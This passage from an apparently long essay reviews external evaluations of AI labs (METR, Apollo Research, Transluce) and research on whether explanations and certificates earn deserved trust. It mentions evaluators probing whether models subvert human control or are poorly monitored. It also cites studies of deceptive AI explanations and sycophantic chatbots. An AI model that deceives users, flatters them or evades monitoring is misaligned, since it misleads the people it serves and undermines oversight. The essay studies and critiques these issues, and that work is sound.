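A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to subvert human control. It may publicly explain the limits on its work, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a shorter project on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

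| Evaluator | Access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, October review of Anthropic's risk report | The internal version of the report only | Anthropic could veto or redact, but did neither |
| METR, team inside Anthropic | Employee-like access for six staff | No veto; narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI can request redactions; facts from staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |
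| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | OpenAI can request redactions; no results on models that only OpenAI uses |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. In return, Transluce may report which requests OpenAI refused, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted findings. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and the choice of partners, but pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged employee-level access in September. Many safety researchers made the same complaint, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

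METR's work on Anthropic shows what such evaluators can find out. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, but accepted the conclusion largely because of other evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". An outsider with access can catch this kind of error, which a reader of the published summary would probably miss.

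In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk from misalignment low. But their main reason was that the models' capabilities were still limited, not that the safeguards or alignment training were good, so their conclusion may not apply to more capable models. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

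METR had much more access for its next assessment, but the public saw less of the evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that this had happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

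Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement, and some doubt its independence. Before the October announcement, Gyges (2026) wrote in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR had too few staff and too many social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority it gave METR. The field is small. Beth Barnes, who founded METR and co-wrote the October review, and Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, both worked at OpenAI when they helped write the 2020 report. Such ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong, and its reviews have been fairly critical. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a bank can't revoke its examiners' authority.

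In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, asked Anthropic for the unredacted assessment. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. She summarised METR's finding that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, and said that Anthropic broadly agreed. But she refused to supply the report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) answered the same day that commercial secrecy justified not publishing the material, but did not justify withholding it from a committee that would treat it as confidential. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

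## What his studies of users found, and whether trust was deserved

Most people will never read an audit of an AI system. At best they will see a label or sentence saying that somebody has checked it, and decide from that how much to trust it. Kroeger has led or co-led two projects on what makes people trust particular technologies, one on autonomous vehicles and one on targeted advertisements. Only the advertising project seems to have led to published results.

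### The autonomous-vehicle project

The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a British public funder, gave the vehicle project £50,000. Kroeger carried it out as a researcher in residence at Connected Places Catapult, an innovation centre in Milton Keynes. He planned to interview drivers, members of the public, businesses, engineers and policy makers, because the little existing research mostly looked at how one person interacts with one machine.

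He also wanted to distinguish trust in the car's technology from trust in safety laws, and trust based on information from trust based on a feeling. The interviews were meant to lead to recommendations on vehicle design, communication with the public and legislation.

The project's central principle was "trust only where trust is due". According to Coventry University, nobody benefits from clever communication that increases trust "no matter what", so the vehicles must first become trustworthy. This principle is demanding for a project that also aimed to increase trust, because Kroeger should have recommended ways to reduce trust if the interviews had shown that drivers already trusted the cars too much. In its description of the project, the university mentions only ways to increase trust.

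According to the description, the five groups themselves also define what counts as trustworthy. That makes sense for values, since passengers can decide how much privacy they would give up for a faster journey. But it makes less sense for facts such as whether a car can detect a cyclist in fog, which don't depend on anyone's definition and can't be settled by interviews.

The project's design is on record, but Kroeger doesn't appear to have published any findings from it, apart from a few remarks about autonomous vehicles in his 2020 essay.

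### An experiment with targeted advertisements

The second project had a similar aim. In *Social Explainability for trustworthy AI*, Slocombe and Kroeger proposed to develop explanations that would help users reach "appropriate trust" and avoid harm online. They wanted to build on system trust, the kind that air passengers place in aviation. A social explanation therefore describes the rules, values and oversight around an AI system instead of its technical workings.

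Kroeger and colleagues first held four group sessions with 24 people in total, whose average age was 24. Each group chose some familiar systems, such as Alexa or face recognition. The participants spent ten minutes listing anything they wanted to know about these systems, technical or not, and then discussed their lists. They asked what a system had learned about them, how well it protected their data, whether it made mistakes, who controlled AI and which laws applied to it. They also wanted explanations they could understand.

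The researchers then wrote four kinds of text to go with online advertisements for roofing, project management and electronics:

| Text | Subject | Excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | How the algorithm chose the ad | "Relevance to offline activity is 30%" |
| Certification | Outside approval | "This ad generation AI has been certified by the Information Commissioner's Office" |
| Disclosure | What happens to the data | "will only be stored for 24 hours" |
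| Integrity | The company's values | "We value your right to privacy; therefore, we will not pass on your data" |

The technical text listed five factors with percentages that added up to 100. The other three explanations were social, and each had three versions, one for each product. Five of these nine versions also gave an earlier search, for instance for carpentry tools, as the reason the ad appeared. Kroeger and colleagues counted these five as combined explanations, meaning social explanations with a little technical information added. The five were all three disclosure texts, one certification text and one integrity text.

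The main study took place online with 350 people in the UK, aged 18 to 77. Most saw either three ads with technical texts or three with social or combined texts, but 40 people saw both sets. After each ad, they rated two statements from 0 to 5: "I am confident in the system" and "I like using the system for decision making". The trust score was the average of the two ratings.

### What the experiment found

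The mean trust score was 2.32, slightly below the midpoint of the scale. Across all participants, the type of explanation had no significant effect (Wald chi-square 3.347, p = .188). But explanation type interacted strongly with digital literacy (Wald chi-square 40.573, p < .001), so the effect of an explanation depended on the reader's digital literacy.

Technical explanations produced the widest differences in trust. Participants who rated their digital skills as excellent trusted the system most after reading a technical text, while those who rated their skills as only satisfactory trusted it least after reading one. These opposite effects help explain why the overall averages differed so little. Those who rated their skills as "good" gave similar scores whatever they read. Among people who read social or combined texts, trust was fairly similar across the three groups.

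Adding the sentence about past searches raised trust a little in every group, although Kroeger and colleagues had expected the combined texts to appeal mainly to the middle group. A second analysis, which left out the technical texts, confirmed that people trusted combined explanations more than purely social ones. The difference was significant for certification (p = .005) and integrity (p = .045). The researchers write in their abstract that social explanations work best for the least skilled users, but even those users trusted the combined texts slightly more.

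The reason the combined texts did better is less clear. The disclosure texts scored highest, but all of them included a sentence about past searches, so the study can't separate the effect of that sentence from the effect of the promise about data. For certification and integrity, only one of the three product ads carried the extra sentence, so some of the difference could come from the product, if people find an ad for electronics less annoying than one for roofing.

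The researchers suggest giving all users the same social explanation and letting them choose how much technical detail to add. A website could easily do this with a "more details" button. This seems sensible, although the experiment did not test it.

There are several other reasons for caution:

- **The measure of trust was crude.** It had only two items, and "I like using the system for decision making" is an odd thing to ask about advertising, which most people receive rather than use.
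- **Participants rated their own digital literacy.** Only 17.7%, or about 62 people, chose the lowest category, and only some of them saw technical texts. All of them could use an online survey platform, so people with really poor skills were missing. Few of those with "excellent" skills were likely to be experts.
- **Little was at stake.** A badly chosen ad for roofing costs the viewer almost nothing. A defendant might react very differently to a sentence about the certification of a bail algorithm.
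- **The technical texts were longer.** They took more effort to read, which may have lowered their scores.
- **The combined texts contained very little technical information.** Highly skilled users trusted them less than the technical texts, but this doesn't show that social information put those users off. They may just have wanted more detail.

The study also had no group that saw the ads without an explanation, because the technical texts served as the control. Its results can therefore show how the texts compare, but not whether any of them raised trust above what people would have felt anyway.

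### How lay users make sense of AI

Later research supports the experiment's premise that people without technical training judge AI largely on non-technical grounds. TRR 318's *Project B03*, part of a German research programme based in Paderborn, studied 63 lay users in Germany and the UK between 2021 and 2025, using surveys, digital diaries, interviews and group discussions. Political and social considerations often mattered more to them than technical ones. In *Making sense of AI*, Jimenez, Kim and Fitzgerald (2026) also analysed diaries and group discussions, and found that people explained AI through everyday categories rather than accurate technical definitions. Jimenez appears to have worked on the Paderborn project too, so the two findings may not be independent.

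*Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) describes a study in which Vienna residents helped create a digital tool that showed people their carbon footprints. The participants appreciated the detailed explanations of data sources and calculations, but these had little effect on whether they intended to use the tool. They trusted it largely because they believed that researchers had made it, rather than a company seeking profit.

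Kroeger's theory would predict this. Judging a tool by its makers makes some sense, because it is often easier to find out who they are and what they stand to gain than whether the tool's calculations are right. But researchers can miscalculate a carbon footprint too, and a company that knows people judge this way can put a university's logo on its website to gain their trust.

### Would a false assurance have worked as well?

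By the vehicle project's principle, the advertising experiment was incomplete. It measured whether statements changed people's trust, but not whether the system deserved it. There was hardly a system to assess, because the ads were static and not tailored to the viewers. The kind of statement that raised trust could therefore be false, since someone could read that an ad appeared "because you have searched for carpentry tools earlier" without ever having searched for any.

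A company that kept everyone's data for ten years could display the same promise to delete it after 24 hours. It would probably get the same scores, because participants in the experiment had no way to tell whether the promise was true.

Kroeger and colleagues acknowledge that a system's capacity to win trust does not necessarily reflect its trustworthiness, and that explanations can win over people who would not trust the system if they fully understood it. They also say that trust scores reveal little about whether participants *should* trust the system. But elsewhere they write about maximising trust among all types of users, which doesn't fit well with the project's aim of "appropriate trust". The study was preliminary, though, and it makes sense to find out whether people respond to social explanations at all before studying whether they respond wisely.

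A test of the principle would need at least two systems, say one that deletes data after a day and one that keeps it. Suppose the researchers show the 24-hour promise with both, and trust in each rises by 0.4 points. The promise has then raised trust without helping people tell the systems apart. An explanation helps only if it widens the gap in trust between the good system and the bad one. It might do that if it included something the company that keeps the data couldn't supply, such as a third-party auditor's report.

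In the 2025 model that Schlicker, Baum and colleagues present in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, people can't observe trustworthiness directly, so they infer it from cues, including certification labels. A cue leads to an accurate judgement only if it is relevant to how trustworthy the system is, if it is available, and if people notice it and use it properly. In the experiment, the 24-hour promise was available and hard to miss, but it wasn't relevant, because it would have read the same whatever happened to the data. Laws can make such promises more relevant by penalising false ones.

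Knowles and colleagues, including Kroeger, suggest that distrust may be the most appropriate response when people have little choice about whether AI affects them. Distrust can also push developers to fix what is wrong, if they take it seriously. They also report concerns that audits could create unwarranted trust, for example when a good score on a statistical measure of fairness discourages people from asking about deeper inequalities.

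### When explanations make errors more convincing

Other researchers have run experiments in which some of the AI's answers were wrong, and their results are not encouraging. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, published in February 2026, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues asked 218 people to rate six job applicants with the help of an AI system. Participants saw each applicant's CV and the system's score. For three applicants, the score was 40% lower than it should have been. Half the participants also received explanations of the scores.

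The researchers had hoped explanations would make the errors easier to notice. People did depart from the wrong scores, but those who had read explanations did so less. Explanations made little difference when the scores were correct, so in this case they increased trusting behaviour mainly where it was least deserved.

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found something similar with deliberate deception in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024). They asked 1,192 Americans to judge whether news headlines or trivia statements were true, then showed them an AI system's verdict, with or without an explanation, and let them change their answers. Deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones, though less so when the reasoning was logically invalid. Neither a habit of careful reflection nor lower trust in AI reliably protected people.

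That experiment used GPT-3, now a very old model, and the researchers selected its best explanations. One of the examples in the paper is also mislabeled. The black box in a plane is bright orange, but the paper treats the claim that it is black as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive. This may be an isolated mistake, and the headlines are the more important part. But the explanations were about the headlines rather than the AI system, so the study is only indirect evidence on statements such as Kroeger's.

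Explanations generally don't seem to be a very powerful way to gain trust. Atf and Lewis combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, so variation in explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. They also distinguish "trust enforcement", which presents selected information to make people trust, from "trust empowerment", which gives people all the relevant information and lets them decide. The integrity text in Kroeger's experiment is closer to enforcement, because readers have to take the company's word for its values.

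### Certificates and results

If people rely on institutions, as Kroeger's theory holds, then a certificate from a well-known institution should help. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) tested this with the comparison group that his experiment lacked. They asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest it. One group got an automated adviser with no information about its quality. A second got one certified by TÜV, a German organisation best known for inspecting cars. A third got one with a mathematical proof that it would follow their preferences, and a fourth got a certified human adviser.

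Neither the certificate nor the proof increased trust. On a scale from 1 to 5, average trust was 3.16 for the adviser without assurance, 3.06 for the one with a certificate and 3.04 for the one with a proof. People whose adviser had a proof felt they understood it better, and their median investment was €65,000 instead of €50,000, but the differences in investment were not statistically significant.

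One possible reason is that the descriptions were unusually honest. Participants read that the certificate did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly, a disclaimer few companies would put next to a seal. The certificate was fictional because TÜV's AI laboratory did not yet certify such systems. Evidence from other studies is mixed. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a paper on AI labels, cites one study in which labels increased trust and another in which they did not.

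People responded much more strongly to results. Tausch and colleagues later told half of the participants that their investment had gained 10% a year over five years, and the other half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust then differed substantially between the two groups. This fits an earlier experiment cited by Knowles and colleagues, in which people trusted a model more after seeing that it was accurate, but usually not after only reading that it was. Results are a better guide than slogans, but they are still unreliable, because a good adviser can lose money in a bad market.

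People can also misread a genuine seal. Tausch and colleagues describe research from the early days of online shopping, in which a seal that covered a shop's business and security practices raised customers' expectations of its products. In the same way, a certificate from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, might lead someone to think better of the roofer in the ad.

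### What people say and what they do

Even an accurate measure of how much people say they trust a system may not predict what they will do. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews cases in which people said they trusted an AI system but didn't use it, and others in which they used one they said they didn't trust. In one study across several cultures, people reported less trust in AI than in humans as moral advisers, yet changed their minds about equally after advice from either.

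*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which this difference matters a lot. Participants discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot, one that tends to tell users what they want to hear. Some saw a label warning them about this. The label slightly reduced their trust in the chatbot's morality and performance, by 0.18 and 0.11 standard deviations, and made them a little less likely to want to use it again. Those are changes in the right direction for a chatbot that flatters people. But the label had little effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced them, and a questionnaire like the one in Kroeger's experiment would have missed that.
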